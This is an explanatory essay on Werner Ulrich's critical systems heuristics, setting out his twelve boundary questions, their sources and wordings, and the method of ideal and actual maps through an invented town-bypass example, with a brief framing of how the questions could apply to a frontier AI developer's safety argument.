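# Ulrich's twelve boundary questions, and an audit of a frontier AI developer's safety argument

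## What a boundary judgement is and where the twelve questions come from

Critical systems heuristics is a method for finding out what a plan, a design or an assertion takes for granted. Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher who was later a professor at Fribourg in Switzerland, set it out in a 1983 book about social planning. The method uses twelve questions about whom a plan serves, who controls it, whose knowledge it rests on, and what happens to people who must live with the results but had no part in making it. "Heuristics" comes from the Greek verb for finding, and Ulrich uses it to mean aids to discovery, as opposed to procedures that compute the answer to a well-defined problem. The method is "critical" because a question such as what would count as an improvement has no single right answer, so people can only examine the assumptions behind their answers.

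Suppose an agricultural adviser recommends a new crop to the farmers of a poor district. Using yields from trial plots and market prices, the adviser concludes that the district will be better off. A local farmer doesn't dispute the yields, but objects that the crop needs money and skills that only some households have. The farmer expects those households to pull ahead and the others to lose ground. The two could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the plan is good, because the adviser is considering the district's harvest and the farmer is considering how its households will fare relative to one another.

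Ulrich uses a case much like this one in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*. In Ulrich's vocabulary, the adviser is making a claim, which is any assertion or suggestion that somebody offers as relevant and justified. Definitions of a problem, proposed solutions, measures of success and statements about what is morally right are all claims, and so is the farmer's objection. Each claim depends on boundary judgements, which are decisions, often unnoticed, about which facts, people and values count as relevant. The adviser has left out the differences between households, perhaps without consciously deciding to.

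The boundary judgements behind a claim make up its reference system, which Ulrich and Martin Reynolds define in their chapter *Critical Systems Heuristics* (2020) as "the context that matters" when somebody weighs a proposition's merits and defects. In practice, it is one set of answers to the twelve questions. This is the sense of "system" in the method's name. The adviser and the farmer judge the same district using different reference systems, and as long as neither notices, each will think the other has the facts wrong. Boundary critique is the systematic effort to uncover and test these judgements. People can apply it to their own claims, or to the claims of others who would rather leave their assumptions unexamined.

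Ulrich describes facts, values and boundary judgements as a triangle in which each corner depends on the other two. Once the adviser widens the boundary to include differences between households, new facts matter, such as who can borrow money for seed, and the total harvest is no longer the obvious measure of success. A change can also start with facts or values. In Ulrich and Reynolds's example of traffic policy, somebody who learns about the climate effects of burning fuel may revise what "improvement" in traffic means, and will then need to look at things that traffic counts don't record.

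### Two ways of being partial

On this account, every claim is partial in two senses. It includes only some of the considerations that somebody might have raised, and it serves some parties better than others. Ulrich and Reynolds call the first selectivity and the second partiality. For them, selectivity leads to partiality when people act on a claim. The adviser's report is only selective while it lies in a drawer. Once a ministry pays for the seed, the households that the report left out start to bear the consequences. The farmer's view is selective too, because it leaves out the people in the nearest town who might have bought cheaper food.

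Ulrich goes further and treats every failure of argument as a boundary judgement. If planners agree that a side effect matters but misjudge it through ignorance or muddle, they have in effect excluded it from their reference system. If powerful people suppress an awkward aspect of a problem, they are talking about something other than what they claim. Treating all these failures as boundary judgements means that one set of questions can cover them. But it also puts an arithmetic error and a decision to ignore the poor in the same category, so anyone using the method still has to say which has happened, since the remedies have little in common.

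### Why drawing the boundary wider does not settle the matter

C. West Churchman (1913–2004), the Berkeley philosopher under whose influence Ulrich developed the method, built a theory of planning on adding what a plan leaves out. According to the University of California's *In Memoriam C. West Churchman*, he had a leading role in developing operations research, the use of scientific methods to improve how organisations run. In what he called the sweep-in process, planners should keep drawing more of the world into their picture until they see the whole problem. Ulrich accepts the sound reasoning behind this process. A change that improves one part can make the whole worse, so "improvement" means little until somebody has said what the whole is.

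Ulrich rejects the idea that sweeping in could ever be enough. He gives two reasons in his replies to readers of *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*. Nobody can claim to have the complete picture, and asking for the *right* context already means asking what ought to count, which more description cannot answer. The adviser could survey every household in the district and would still have to decide whether a gain for many outweighs a loss for a few. Ulrich and Reynolds add that planners cannot check their picture against "the situation" to see whether it is complete, because whatever they can say about the situation is itself a selection.

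Ulrich, who had worked as a policy analyst, also objected to where Churchman's remedy leads. He wrote in 1988 that endless sweeping-in was "a heroic enterprise". If it were the test of good thinking, the best systems thinker would be whoever took on the biggest problem. He proposed testing instead how openly people deal with the boundaries they have drawn. A narrow plan whose makers say what they left out, and why, meets that test more easily than a vast plan that is taken to be complete.

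Ulrich doesn't think any method can certify a boundary as correct. Once people can see what a claim leaves out and whom that hurts, the choice between boundaries becomes a question of legitimacy, which he leaves to democratic institutions. *Critical Systems Heuristics*, a review of 77 papers on the method by Hutcheson, Morton and Blair (2023), reports a reasonable objection from the systems theorist Gerald Midgley. The method depends on debate, and Midgley defines coercion as the closing of debate, so the method fails where people need it most. Ulrich would reply that a challenger can take the question to a wider public, and needs only to make it obvious that the planners had a choice. That is a fair answer where a wider public exists and planners have some reason to care what it thinks. The review also cites a study by Kathy Luckett of quality assurance in South African universities, which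 partly supports both sides. Luckett's findings influenced the final policy, but Luckett remained cautious about how far the method had dealt with power and control.

### From Churchman's categories to Ulrich's

Ulrich took most of his list from Churchman. In *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971), Churchman named nine conditions that anything must meet to count as a goal-seeking system, and Linden, Kuhn and colleagues (2007), in *Churchman's Inquiring Systems*, set out all nine. Ulrich and Reynolds say that these correspond approximately to the first nine of Ulrich's questions. Side by side, the closest pairs look like this:

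| Churchman's condition (1971) | Nearest category in Ulrich's list |
|---|---|
| The system pursues a goal | Purpose |
| It has a measure of performance | Measure of improvement |
| There is a client whose interests it serves | Beneficiary |
| Its components help to produce the performance | Resources |
| Its environment also helps to produce the performance | Decision environment |
| A decision maker can change the performance | Decision maker |
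| A designer forms a conception of the system that can move the decision maker to act | Expert |
| The designer intends to make the system as valuable as possible to the client | Expertise |
| Something built in guarantees that the designer's intention is achievable | Guarantor |

The eighth pair is the loosest, since an intention is hardly a kind of knowledge. More importantly, Churchman's nine conditions include only three people: a client, a designer and a decision maker. He recognises that their interests can diverge. The decision maker controls the resources and may weigh goals differently from the client, and the designer acts morally only when serving a client who has a legal or moral right to the service. But a household left worse off by the new crop has no place in the system unless somebody names it as the client.

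Churchman extended the list to twelve "planning categories" in *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979), adding systems philosophers, enemies of the systems approach, and significance. By "enemies" he meant politics, morality, religion and aesthetics, which are ways of judging that don't try to take in the whole. Ulrich replaced Churchman's three additions because, he and Reynolds explain, they prompt reflection on what a systems approach means in general, whereas a planner needs categories that help to map a particular system. His replacements were the witness, who speaks for people whom a plan harms but does not involve; emancipation, the chance those people have to free themselves from the planners' view; and worldview, which concerns how differing visions of improvement might be reconciled.

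Ulrich kept some of Churchman's thinking about enemies. Churchman advised knowing one's enemy and even loving him, and keeping a contradiction open so that people don't accept a picture just because it is consistent. Ulrich and Reynolds trace boundary critique to this advice. The main difference is that Churchman's enemy was a rival way of thinking, whereas the enemy in Ulrich's last three questions is more likely to be someone who stands to lose from the plan.

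The philosophy behind the list has three main sources. Ulrich took from Immanuel Kant the idea of a system as the totality of conditions on which a judgement depends. Nobody can survey that totality, so anyone who describes a system has made a selection. He took from the American pragmatists, above all Charles Peirce, the maxim that the meaning of an idea lies in its conceivable practical effects, and he applied it to whether a claim is justified as well as to what it means. He took from Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist, the conviction that people can argue rationally about values. But Ulrich thought Habermas had taken on a theoretical foundation that he then had to justify, and Ulrich wanted a tool that would work in ordinary arguments, where the parties are unequal and nobody is perfectly rational.

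### The 1983 book

*Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* grew out of Ulrich's years with Churchman at Berkeley, between 1976 and 1980. In *A Mini-Primer of Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich (2019) describes it as the first systematic attempt to give critical systems thinking both a philosophical foundation and a practical framework. According to Elstob (1998), in a review also titled *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning*, Ulrich wanted planners to examine the values in their own supposedly neutral methods as well as the values of the politicians who employ them, and he rejected the excuse that professionals merely supply the tools. The first part of the book disputes the views of Karl Popper and Habermas, and the second argues for Ulrich's own approach. The third applies that approach to Project Cybersyn, the British cybernetician Stafford Beer's attempt to help run Chile's nationalised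 industries with computers and telex machines between 1971 and 1973, and to a 1976 health plan for Central Puget Sound, the region around Seattle. For each case, Ulrich drew up an ideal map showing how the boundary questions should be answered and an actual map showing how they were answered in practice.

Elstob admired the book but doubted that many systems practitioners would change how they worked because of it. Later evidence supports that doubt. Hutcheson and colleagues searched a large database of research papers and found 111 documents for "critical systems heuristics", compared with 1,250 for soft systems methodology, a better-known way of working with differing views of a problem. They suspect this is partly because the underlying ideas are difficult.

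### Why a safety argument is a fitting subject

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety argument is the developer's case, supported by evidence, that the risk from its AI systems is acceptable.

The twelve questions apply because of the last word of that definition. Tests can show what a model does under given conditions, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on which harms the developer counted, against what benefit, and for whom. These are boundary judgements, however good the tests are. Many more people are also concerned than are involved. Ulrich (2001), in *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique*, distinguishes the system that the people making a claim have in mind from the wider context of application, which includes everyone the claim may affect. For a powerful AI model, that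 context includes people who have never used it.

Most of those people could not check the developer's evidence. Ulrich argues that experts and lay people still "meet as equals" over boundary judgements. Somebody who cannot interpret the results of a dangerous-capability test can still ask whose injury would have counted as a failure. This equality does not extend to technical questions, such as whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, which need people who know about weapons and models.

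A safety argument needs boundaries because no document could cover every harm, and a developer that publishes its reasoning at least gives outsiders something to question. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is part of a series in which the company argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Limiting the argument to catastrophic risk is itself a boundary judgement, and quite possibly a sensible one, but it excludes every smaller harm before any evidence is considered.

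## The twelve questions and the two ways of asking them

Ulrich arranged his questions in a grid with four rows, one for each source of influence on a claim. The three questions in each row cover, in order, a social role, the concern of the people in that role, and the problem of reconciling such concerns when they compete. The table paraphrases Ulrich and Reynolds's 2020 version and gives each question only in its "is" form.

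| Source of influence | Social role | The role's concern | Problem of reconciling such concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation (the involved) | 1. Beneficiary: whom do the planners intend to serve? | 2. Purpose: what is the plan for? | 3. Measure of improvement: what counts as success? |
| Control (the involved) | 4. Decision maker: who controls the conditions of success? | 5. Resources: which of those conditions are under the plan's control? | 6. Decision environment: which of them lie outside the decision maker's control? |
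| Knowledge (the involved) | 7. Expert: who provides relevant knowledge and skills? | 8. Expertise: which knowledge and skills are relevant? | 9. Guarantor: what do people regard as assurance of success? |
| Legitimacy (the affected) | 10. Witness: who represents people whom the plan harms but does not involve? | 11. Emancipation: what chance do those people have to express their interests and be free of the plan's worldview? | 12. Worldview: what room is there for reconciling rival views of the plan? |

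Questions 1 to 9 concern the involved, who take part as beneficiaries, decision makers or experts. Questions 10 to 12 concern the affected, who bear the consequences without taking part. These are roles, so one person can hold several. For example, a traffic engineer who helps plan a road beside her own home is involved as an expert and affected as a resident.

Ulrich has published the questions in more than one wording. In his 2005 introduction, each question has two parts. The first names the category, and the second, beginning "That is", defines it. When a reader of his 2022 article complained that the questions were wordy, Ulrich replied that the second part makes the intent clear and that most people can drop it once they have understood. The 2020 grid drops it for all readers, and the meaning changes in several places. Ulrich repeated the 2005 wording in 2022, so the grid has not replaced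 it. An older and fuller wording appears in *Critical Systems Heuristics* by Flood and Jackson (1991), who tried the questions on a London police plan to stop people carrying knives and other weapons.

An invented case illustrates the differences. A main road runs down the high street of a small town, and the county transport authority wants to build a bypass around the northern edge. It argues that the bypass would be an improvement because its traffic model forecasts that the average commuter would save nine minutes a day. The residents of the northern edge, who now look out on fields, would have the road 200 metres from their bedrooms.

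### Motivation: beneficiary, purpose and measure of improvement

The 2020 wording of question 1 is about the "intended" beneficiary, which in the bypass case means commuters. In 2005 Ulrich defined the question as whose interests the plan serves. Under that definition, the answer must also include the farmer who owns the fields around the new junction and can sell them for warehouses. The older wording is more useful for examining an existing plan, since planners can always name the people they meant to help.

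A poor answer names a group so large that it seems to leave nobody out, such as "the town" or "the public". Another reader of Ulrich's 2022 article recalls his example of an engineer who tells the people of an area that a new dam will benefit all of them economically. When somebody asks how the engineer knows how the money will be shared, the engineer has only assumed it. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest a prompt that makes such answers harder to give: whom would we ideally like to serve, but realistically can't?

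The answer to question 2 should describe the plan's consequences rather than repeat its stated aim. Ulrich's 2005 definition equates the purpose with the consequences, and the wording in Flood and Jackson explicitly sets declared intentions aside. Their police case shows how much this can change the answer. In Lambeth, a London borough, the declared intention was to enforce the law. One consequence was frustration among officers, because they needed as much suspicion to stop and search people as to arrest them. Some people who carried knives saw the policy as an attack on their right to protect themselves.

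This is an odd use of the word "purpose", and the transport authority could fairly object that nobody wants to move lorry noise from the high street to the northern edge. But if the authority knows this will happen and goes ahead, it has accepted the noise as part of the plan, so an answer that mentions only faster journeys is incomplete.

Question 3 is how anyone could tell that the consequences, "taken together", amount to an improvement. Minutes saved is a measure of one consequence, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of it can't show whether shorter journeys and lost sleep add up to a better town. People also tend to choose measures they already have figures for. Flood and Jackson point out that the standard crime statistics covered only reported crime, and so missed the offences that victims were too frightened to report. Ulrich and Reynolds allow qualitative answers as well as numbers,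 so "people on the northern edge can sleep with their windows open" could be part of a measure.

### Control: decision maker, resources and decision environment

Under Ulrich's 2005 test, the decision maker is whoever can change the measure of improvement, while under the 2020 wording it is whoever controls the conditions of success. These can be different people, and neither is necessarily the person who signs the plan. Suppose the finance ministry requires every road scheme to be justified by the time it saves. The ministry is the decision maker by the 2005 test, even though it has never looked at the route, but the transport authority is the decision maker by the 2020 test because it controls the money and the land.

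Using the older test, Flood and Jackson identified three decision makers in the police case. The police decided when a crime counted as cleared up. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, could change what counted as a weapons offence. Flood and Jackson also included the mass media, because they influence how the public judges the police. That makes the category too broad, since by the same reasoning almost anyone with an audience would be a decision maker. Ulrich and Reynolds offer more practical prompts, which combine both tests and add a third. They ask who can redefine the measure, who already controls the resources, and who could stop the plan.

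A plan's conditions of success are the things it needs in order to work. Those the decision maker can control are resources, and the rest make up the decision environment. Anything that makes no difference to success belongs in neither category. Ulrich and Reynolds count political support and social networks as resources, along with money. The environment can include the weather, but also other public bodies, private firms and chance. For the bypass, the budget, the route and the power to buy land are resources, while fuel prices and local employers' decisions about where to put their offices are part of the environment.

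The usual mistake is to treat something as given when the decision maker could influence it. The transport authority might list traffic growth as part of the environment and plan the road to cope with it, even though the authority also runs the county's buses and a better service would slow the growth. In 2005 Ulrich suggested considering the environment from the viewpoint of people who are not involved. He doesn't explain why, but a resident who waits forty minutes for a bus is more likely than the authority to notice that the buses were left out. The 2020 grid doesn't include this suggestion.

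People can also claim more control than they have. The authority may count on lorries leaving the high street, but the drivers choose their own route. If it lists that choice among its resources, it is unlikely to have a plan for what to do if the drivers stay on the old road.

The boundary depends on who the decision maker is. Flood and Jackson placed unemployment, bad housing, unstable family life and ineffective schooling in the environment of the police plan. That is reasonable if the decision maker is a police superintendent, but less convincing if it is the Home Office, which belongs to a government with policies on employment, housing and schools.

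### Knowledge: expert, expertise and guarantor

Question 7 is about who provides the knowledge behind a plan. Ulrich's 2005 wording refers to people who are "considered" experts, while the 2020 grid refers to people who provide relevant knowledge. These may be different people, so an authority can make two kinds of error. It may rely on a qualified consultant who knows nothing useful about this town, or it may never contact somebody who has useful knowledge. In the police case, Flood and Jackson proposed treating the attacker as an expert, because attackers have first-hand experience of the conditions that lead to weapons offences. A list of job titles is a poor answer to question 7 because it would reveal neither error.

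Question 8 concerns what kind of knowledge counts as expertise, whoever has it. The bypass would cut across the path that children from the northern edge take to school. Their parents know how many children use the path and what they do when it floods. If the authority accepts only figures from its own traffic counters, it has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the parents' knowledge is not expertise.

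The guarantor is harder to identify, partly because the same thing can be both expertise and guarantor. The traffic model is expertise because it contains what engineers know about how drivers choose their routes. It becomes a guarantor when the authority cites the forecast as its reason to believe the town will be better off. A practical way to separate the two is to ask what would happen if the experts were wrong. If only another run of the same model could reveal a mistake in the forecast, the authority has expertise but very little assurance.

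Ulrich developed this category from Kant's question "What may I hope?" As Flood and Jackson explain it, nothing can absolutely guarantee that planning will lead to improvement. Planners should therefore collect as many imperfect guarantees as they can, by consulting various experts and groups with a stake in the outcome, and should go on thinking about what could still go wrong. The wording of question 9 that they print lists several things on which planners commonly rely:

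- the theoretical competence of experts, or agreement among them
- the validity of data
- mathematical models and computer simulations
- political support from interest groups
- the experience and intuition of the people involved

Any of these may give some assurance. Any of them may also be a false guarantor, which only appears to give it.

Ulrich and Reynolds describe two ways expertise can cause this kind of deception. The expertise may be incomplete or incompetent, as when experts use a model of car traffic to predict how many people will walk. Or the experts may claim an authority that leaves no room for unforeseen events or other points of view. For a planning project in Botswana, Ulrich and Reynolds list three false guarantors to avoid. "Scientism" relies solely on objective and statistical facts, "managerialism" solely on helping people to communicate, and "populism" solely on the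 loudest collective voice.

The important word in these definitions is "solely". A good forecast and a well-run consultation would both be useful to the authority, and so would a petition from 9,000 commuters, as evidence of how many people are tired of the queue. The authority deceives itself when it treats one of these as enough. Neither the petition nor a consultation at which everybody feels heard provides evidence about noise at night.

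Ulrich and Reynolds also ask planning groups to classify their guarantors as true, false or doubtful. If there are no absolute guarantees, "true" can't mean certain. The most sensible reading is that a guarantor is true or false for a particular result. For example, traffic surveys from similar bypasses might be good assurance that commuters will save time, but not that the residents will be able to sleep.

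The change of wording matters most for the guarantor question. In 2005 Ulrich defined the guarantor as whatever those involved rely on to ensure that *improvement* will follow, while the 2020 version refers to successful *implementation*. An experienced building firm is excellent assurance that the road will open on time and within budget, but the road could still leave the town worse off. Organisations usually have plenty of evidence that they can carry out their plans, so they can easily give a confident answer to the 2020 question without showing that those plans will improve anything.

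### Legitimacy: witness, emancipation and worldview

Some of those who need a witness can't argue their own case, such as future generations and non-human nature, which Ulrich's 2005 wording mentions. "We took the residents' interests into account" is a poor answer to question 10, because it makes the planners the witness, and planners have a reason to conclude that they have done enough. For any other candidate, Ulrich and Reynolds ask on what basis that person claims to speak for the others. For example, a residents' association with four active households may represent only those households.

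A resident who joined the authority's steering group could speak there in person and have some influence. But the resident would then be one of the involved, and the neighbours who didn't join would still need a witness.

The 2020 grid limits question 10 to people who are "negatively" affected, whereas the 2005 version covers everyone affected but not involved. The newer wording is more focused, but it requires someone to decide whose losses count before anyone speaks for them. The authority might say that a household on the northern edge will gain because the bypass will raise its house's value, while the household might care more about being able to sleep. Under the older wording, the household is entitled to a witness without first proving that it has lost.

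The emancipation question is probably the hardest of the twelve to answer well, because it is easy to mistake consultation for emancipation. In 2005 Ulrich wrote of freeing the affected from "the premises and promises of those involved". The authority's main premise is that travel time is what counts, and its promises are a quieter high street and a noise barrier. Suppose it asks the residents to choose between a three-metre barrier and a four-metre one. They can express a preference, but only about a detail of the authority's solution. They would be free of its worldview if they could argue that the county should improve the buses and leave the fields alone, with a real chance of changing the decision. The 2020 wording includes both expression and freedom, but many organisations would offer only expression.

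Another partial answer is compensation, which Ulrich and Reynolds mention, along with rights, as something planners can offer. It may be fair to pay a household for the loss of its quiet, but doing so means accepting the authority's premise that quiet can be traded against minutes. The older wording of question 11 sets a stricter standard, taken from Kant, that planners should treat the people affected as ends in themselves and not merely as means to other people's purposes. Flood and Jackson thought that people who carried weapons risked becoming mere means, because the police were working toward better crime figures.

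People who use the method also disagree about what emancipation means. Hutcheson and colleagues found that researchers often take it to mean advocacy for a marginalised group. Ulrich aims for what he calls methodological emancipation, in which all parties have as equal a chance as possible to state their concerns. By that definition, the farmer who will profit from the junction deserves the same hearing as the residents. In practice the farmer may already have a lawyer, so making the chances equal would still mean giving the residents most of the help.

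In question 12, a worldview is mainly an idea of what would count as improvement. The transport authority regards travel time as a cost, so it thinks a good region is one people can cross quickly. Some residents may think a good town is one they seldom need to leave. In 2005, Ulrich asked which worldview determines the plan, what other visions of improvement the planners consider, and how they reconcile them. The 2020 question is only what room there is for reconciling them.

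Under the 2020 wording, the authority could answer "we held a public meeting" and never reveal its own view. Under the 2005 wording, it could hide the disagreement by answering "sustainable mobility", a phrase almost anybody could accept. It therefore makes sense to ask both for the authority's view and for the place where people can dispute it. The version in Flood and Jackson adds a useful check on whether the worldview behind the plan belongs to the involved or the affected. The London plan was supposed to bring in schools, churches and other local bodies, but Flood and Jackson still expected the police view to dominate, because the police would largely determine how to measure success and, to some extent, who came to the meetings.

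### The is mode and the ought mode

Each question can be asked in two modes. In the is mode, people describe the boundary judgements that are being made, and in the ought mode, they describe the ones they think should be made. Ulrich points out that both modes deal with facts and values. If the authority puts a price on a minute of a commuter's time and none on a resident's sleep, it is making a value judgement, which belongs in the is mode because the authority is in fact making it. The claim that the authority should count journeys on foot belongs in the ought mode, though it is about which facts are relevant.

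The "is" answers form the actual map, and the "ought" answers form the ideal map, which always reflects somebody's point of view. The table below continues the invented example, with "ought" answers from a town councillor who would accept a bypass on certain conditions.

| Category | Is | Ought, according to the councillor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | Commuters who drive; the farmer at the junction | Everyone who lives in the town or travels through it, with or without a car |
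| 2. Purpose | Faster car journeys; noise moves to the northern edge | Easier travel that leaves every neighbourhood fit to sleep in |
| 3. Measure of improvement | Minutes saved per commuter | Journey times by car, by bus and on foot, together with night noise at the worst-placed homes |
| 4. Decision maker | The transport authority, using the finance ministry's measure | The elected county council, with the town's agreement on the measure |
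| 5. Resources | Budget, route, land purchase, bus services, the authority's own traffic modellers | Budget, route, land purchase, bus services |
| 6. Decision environment | Fuel prices, employers' locations, drivers' choices | The same, plus noise limits, independent modellers and an outside review after opening |
| 7. Expert | The authority's engineers | Independent modellers, noise specialists, bus drivers and residents |
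| 8. Expertise | Traffic engineering and cost estimates | The same, plus knowledge of noise, sleep and how people use the footpaths |
| 9. Guarantor | The model's forecast | Results from similar roads, noise readings after opening, and a legal duty to act on them |
| 10. Witness | The official who writes the authority's noise assessment | An advocate whom the northern residents choose and the county pays |
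| 11. Emancipation | A choice between two heights of noise barrier | A right to oppose the road and to propose aims other than saving time |
| 12. Worldview | Travel time is a cost to reduce; one evening meeting for questions | Hearings on what the town wants from its roads, before the council chooses a route |

The authority could agree with everything in the "is" column. "The measure is minutes saved per commuter" is only a description until somebody compares it with a view of what the measure should be. Anyone who criticises a plan has such a view, and in the ought mode they have to state it. Other people can then see the standard and reject it. A commuter might reply that commuters ought to be the main beneficiaries, since they sit in the queue every morning. That commuter would see no gap between "is" and "ought" in the first row.

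This is why Ulrich says contrasting the two sets of answers allows an evaluation "without any illusion of objectivity". He expects the answers to differ more often than not, and treats each difference as a sign of an unresolved boundary issue. The planners aren't necessarily at fault. The difference over question 3 may mean the authority has chosen a bad measure, or that the councillor wants something that would cost too much to measure.

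The ought mode is also useful in conversation, and the reader who recalled the dam example describes using it in teaching. Participants first ask an expert the "is" questions, which the expert can usually answer easily. Then somebody asks, "Is what you just said how it should be?" An engineer can look up the current measure of improvement in a file, but everyone else in the room can also discuss whether it is the right measure.

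An ought answer can be worth trying even if few people would accept it. Flood and Jackson asked what would change if the potential attacker were a client of the police strategy. They thought attention would turn to the causes of attacks, including class and race differences, and to developing a sense of social responsibility. A victim might well find it offensive to call an attacker a client. But the exercise showed that the existing plan treated people who carried weapons purely as the problem and had not considered what might make them stop.

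### What the decision maker should not control

Question 6 changes the most in the ought mode. In the is mode, the decision environment consists of things that happen to be beyond the decision maker's control, such as fuel prices. In the ought mode, it consists of things that *should* be beyond the decision maker's control, including some they could easily take over. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that everybody else would otherwise depend entirely on the people in charge. A plan may begin with good intentions and become corrupt or harmful as circumstances change, so something outside the plan needs to be able to stop it.

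Their main example is expertise, which they think should be partly independent of the decision maker. The traffic modellers therefore move from the resources to the decision environment in the councillor's map. While the authority employs the modellers, it can ask for another forecast whenever it dislikes the first. The forecast is then weak assurance, however competent the modellers are, so a bad answer to question 6 can create a false guarantor under question 9. Similarly, the noise limits would not protect anyone if the authority could raise them after opening the road.

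But if others control too many of the conditions of success, the authority may be unable to finish anything, and it can blame them when the road fails. The ought answers to questions 5 and 6 must therefore leave the decision maker with enough control to be responsible for the result.

Ulrich and Reynolds also say that in an ideal world the roles of beneficiary, decision maker, expert and witness would converge. They have in mind people who share land and look after it themselves. Outside checks would still be needed, because if the residents of the northern edge ran the transport authority, they might well route the road past other people's houses to protect their own sleep.

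### A proposed third boundary

*Introducing Critical Systems Heuristics 2.0* (Goede and Goede, 2025) proposes adding a third boundary to the framework. According to the paper, the method traditionally considers two, one between resources and environment and the other between the involved and the affected. With the third, users would also consider the causal structures that may be at work in an organisation and possible feedback loops, in which an effect acts back on its cause.

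Goede and Goede started with poorly designed information systems at work. When employees can't do their jobs properly with the official system, they find workarounds, which make it harder for the organisation to enforce its own rules. To make sense of this, Goede and Goede considered critical realism, the philosophical view that underlying structures, often hidden, produce the events people observe. They hope the third boundary will help people understand a system's unintended consequences, including those for people who had no part in planning it.

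For the bypass, the third boundary might bring in a loop in which quicker journeys encourage people to move to villages beyond the town and drive to work. Traffic increases, the nine minutes saved shrink to three, and ten years later the authority proposes to widen the road to save time. Someone using the existing questions could discover this, especially with Ulrich's 2005 wording, which includes a plan's consequences in its purpose. But none of the twelve specifically prompts people to ask whether a consequence will undermine the plan's success.

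Taking the loop into account would change several answers. The measure of improvement would have to cover ten or twenty years instead of the first few months. If the traffic model assumes a fixed number of drivers, it would be a false guarantor even of the time saved. The people already living in the villages would also count among the affected.

Hutcheson and colleagues had already noted that the method may not be enough to uncover cause and effect where power is unequal. They suggested combining it with other methods, as in a study of small beef farms in Indonesia. The researchers in that study used Ulrich's questions because the farmers had little power in the food system, then drew causal loop diagrams to find where a change would do the most good. Combining methods in this way leaves the twelve questions unchanged, while Goede and Goede's approach would make causes part of the framework,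 where they would be harder to skip. According to ISSS's *Mini Symposium 2025 Oct 30* (2025), a record of a talk to the International Society for the Systems Sciences, Roelien Goede's current project goes further and extends the method to organisations' traditions and internal policies.

The main drawback of the third boundary is that it would make the method more technical, and so weaken the equal footing that Ulrich wants for lay people and experts. A resident who asks whether a new road will fill up with new drivers is asking about cause and effect, and will soon need help from a traffic modeller. A causal diagram would also involve boundary judgements, because whoever draws one for the bypass has to decide whether to include the villages, the bus service and the warehouses at the junction.

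## How an audit with the questions proceeds and what it can show

The councillor's table of answers about the bypass is the raw material for an audit, but it doesn't yet assess anything. Somebody still has to say exactly which claim it is about, compare the two columns and work out which differences matter. In outline, an audit has five steps:

1. Fix the claim, in one sentence if possible, and note who is making it.
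2. Write the ideal map, and say whose ideals it contains.
3. Write the actual map, using documents, interviews and observation.
4. Compare the two maps, and ask what each difference would mean for the people concerned.
5. Revise any answers that now look wrong, then check whether the others still fit.

The steps only put the material in order, and anyone who follows them will probably go round more than once.

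The first step, which is easy to skip, is to identify the claim being audited. The transport authority might claim on the same page that the bypass would be an improvement because commuters would save nine minutes a day, that the northern route is better than the southern one, and that the traffic model is accurate. These claims have different reference systems. The residents' sleep matters to the first two but not to the third. An auditor who switches from one claim to another may refute something the authority never said.

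For the maps, Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that beginners take the questions in a slightly different order from their numbering. Within each row, the concern comes first, then the role, then the problem of reconciling concerns. The auditor starts by asking what the plan's purpose is, then whose purpose it is, and then how anyone could measure success. In the last row, the auditor asks how the plan might look coercive to an opponent before looking for somebody to speak for that opponent. People can drop this order whenever it gets in the way, because each answer leads to the others.

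### Why the ideal map often comes first

Ulrich and Reynolds often ask how a situation should be before describing how it is, though the opposite order may seem more natural. They do this for two reasons. First, many people find it easier to talk about their hopes than to analyse the assumptions behind a current plan. In a group of strangers, talking about hopes also builds some trust while everyone gets used to the questions. Second, the auditor's standard is stated before the assessment begins, so nobody can mistake the assessment for a neutral description.

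Writing the ideal map first also makes it harder for someone auditing another person's plan to choose ideals that the plan happens to fail. Some ideals written before a close reading of the plan will be naive, and the auditor should say so when changing them later.

Ulrich says the order of the maps depends on what people want from the exercise. In the classroom method described earlier, the expert answers the "is" questions first. Whichever map comes first, the actual map usually takes more work because its answers have to be true of the plan. In a field case in Botswana, gathering those answers took more time than any other part of the study.

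### Testing the answers

Ulrich and Reynolds separate two tasks that overlap in practice. "Unfolding" makes boundary judgements explicit, and "questioning", which takes two forms, tests whether they are relevant, justified and ethically defensible.

In boundary reflection, people compare their own "is" answers with their own "ought" answers. Suppose the authority's chief planner believes a road scheme ought to serve everybody in the town, but then sees that her measure of improvement counts only commuters. She has found the mismatch without an opponent, and she must either change the measure or admit that she cares more about commuters than she thought.

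In boundary discourse, people compare their answers with somebody else's. The planner and a resident of the northern edge may have argued for a year about whether the traffic forecast is correct. When they compare their maps, they find that they disagree about what the road should achieve, and that the resident would oppose the road even if the forecast were correct. Ulrich and Reynolds hope that such a comparison will let people agree on what the issue is, even if they still disagree about the solution.

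Reflection has an obvious weakness because people can't notice an omission that both maps share. If the planner has never thought about the children who walk to school across the route, her "ought" answers will leave them out too. A complete match between the two maps may therefore mean only that their author is satisfied. Discourse can correct this if the right people take part. But Ulrich points out that deciding whom to consult is itself a boundary judgement, so a badly chosen group can repeat the planner's mistake.

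### How one new answer changes the others

The twelve answers depend on one another, so an auditor can't revise one and assume that the rest still hold. Suppose the authority agrees to measure night noise at the worst-placed homes as well as the minutes that commuters save. Several other answers then have to change:

- **Resources:** The budget must now pay for a quieter road surface, and the authority needs some way to keep lorries off the road at night.
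- **Decision maker:** If only the town council can ban night lorries, the council now controls one of the conditions of success.
- **Experts:** The authority's engineers can predict traffic, but they need help from a noise specialist, and from residents who know which sounds wake them.
- **Guarantor:** A forecast of journey times gives no assurance about noise, so somebody will have to take readings after the road opens.

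These changes require the authority to spend money and give up some control, so it might be tempted to announce the new measure and change nothing else. If an auditor finds that the measure of improvement has changed but the budget, the experts and the guarantor have not, the authority probably hasn't started to use the new measure.

Facts, values and boundary judgements are also linked, as the twelve answers are. Ulrich and Reynolds call examining each of the three in the light of the other two "systemic triangulation". In social science, triangulation means studying an issue with several sources of data. Ulrich's version also varies the values and the boundaries.

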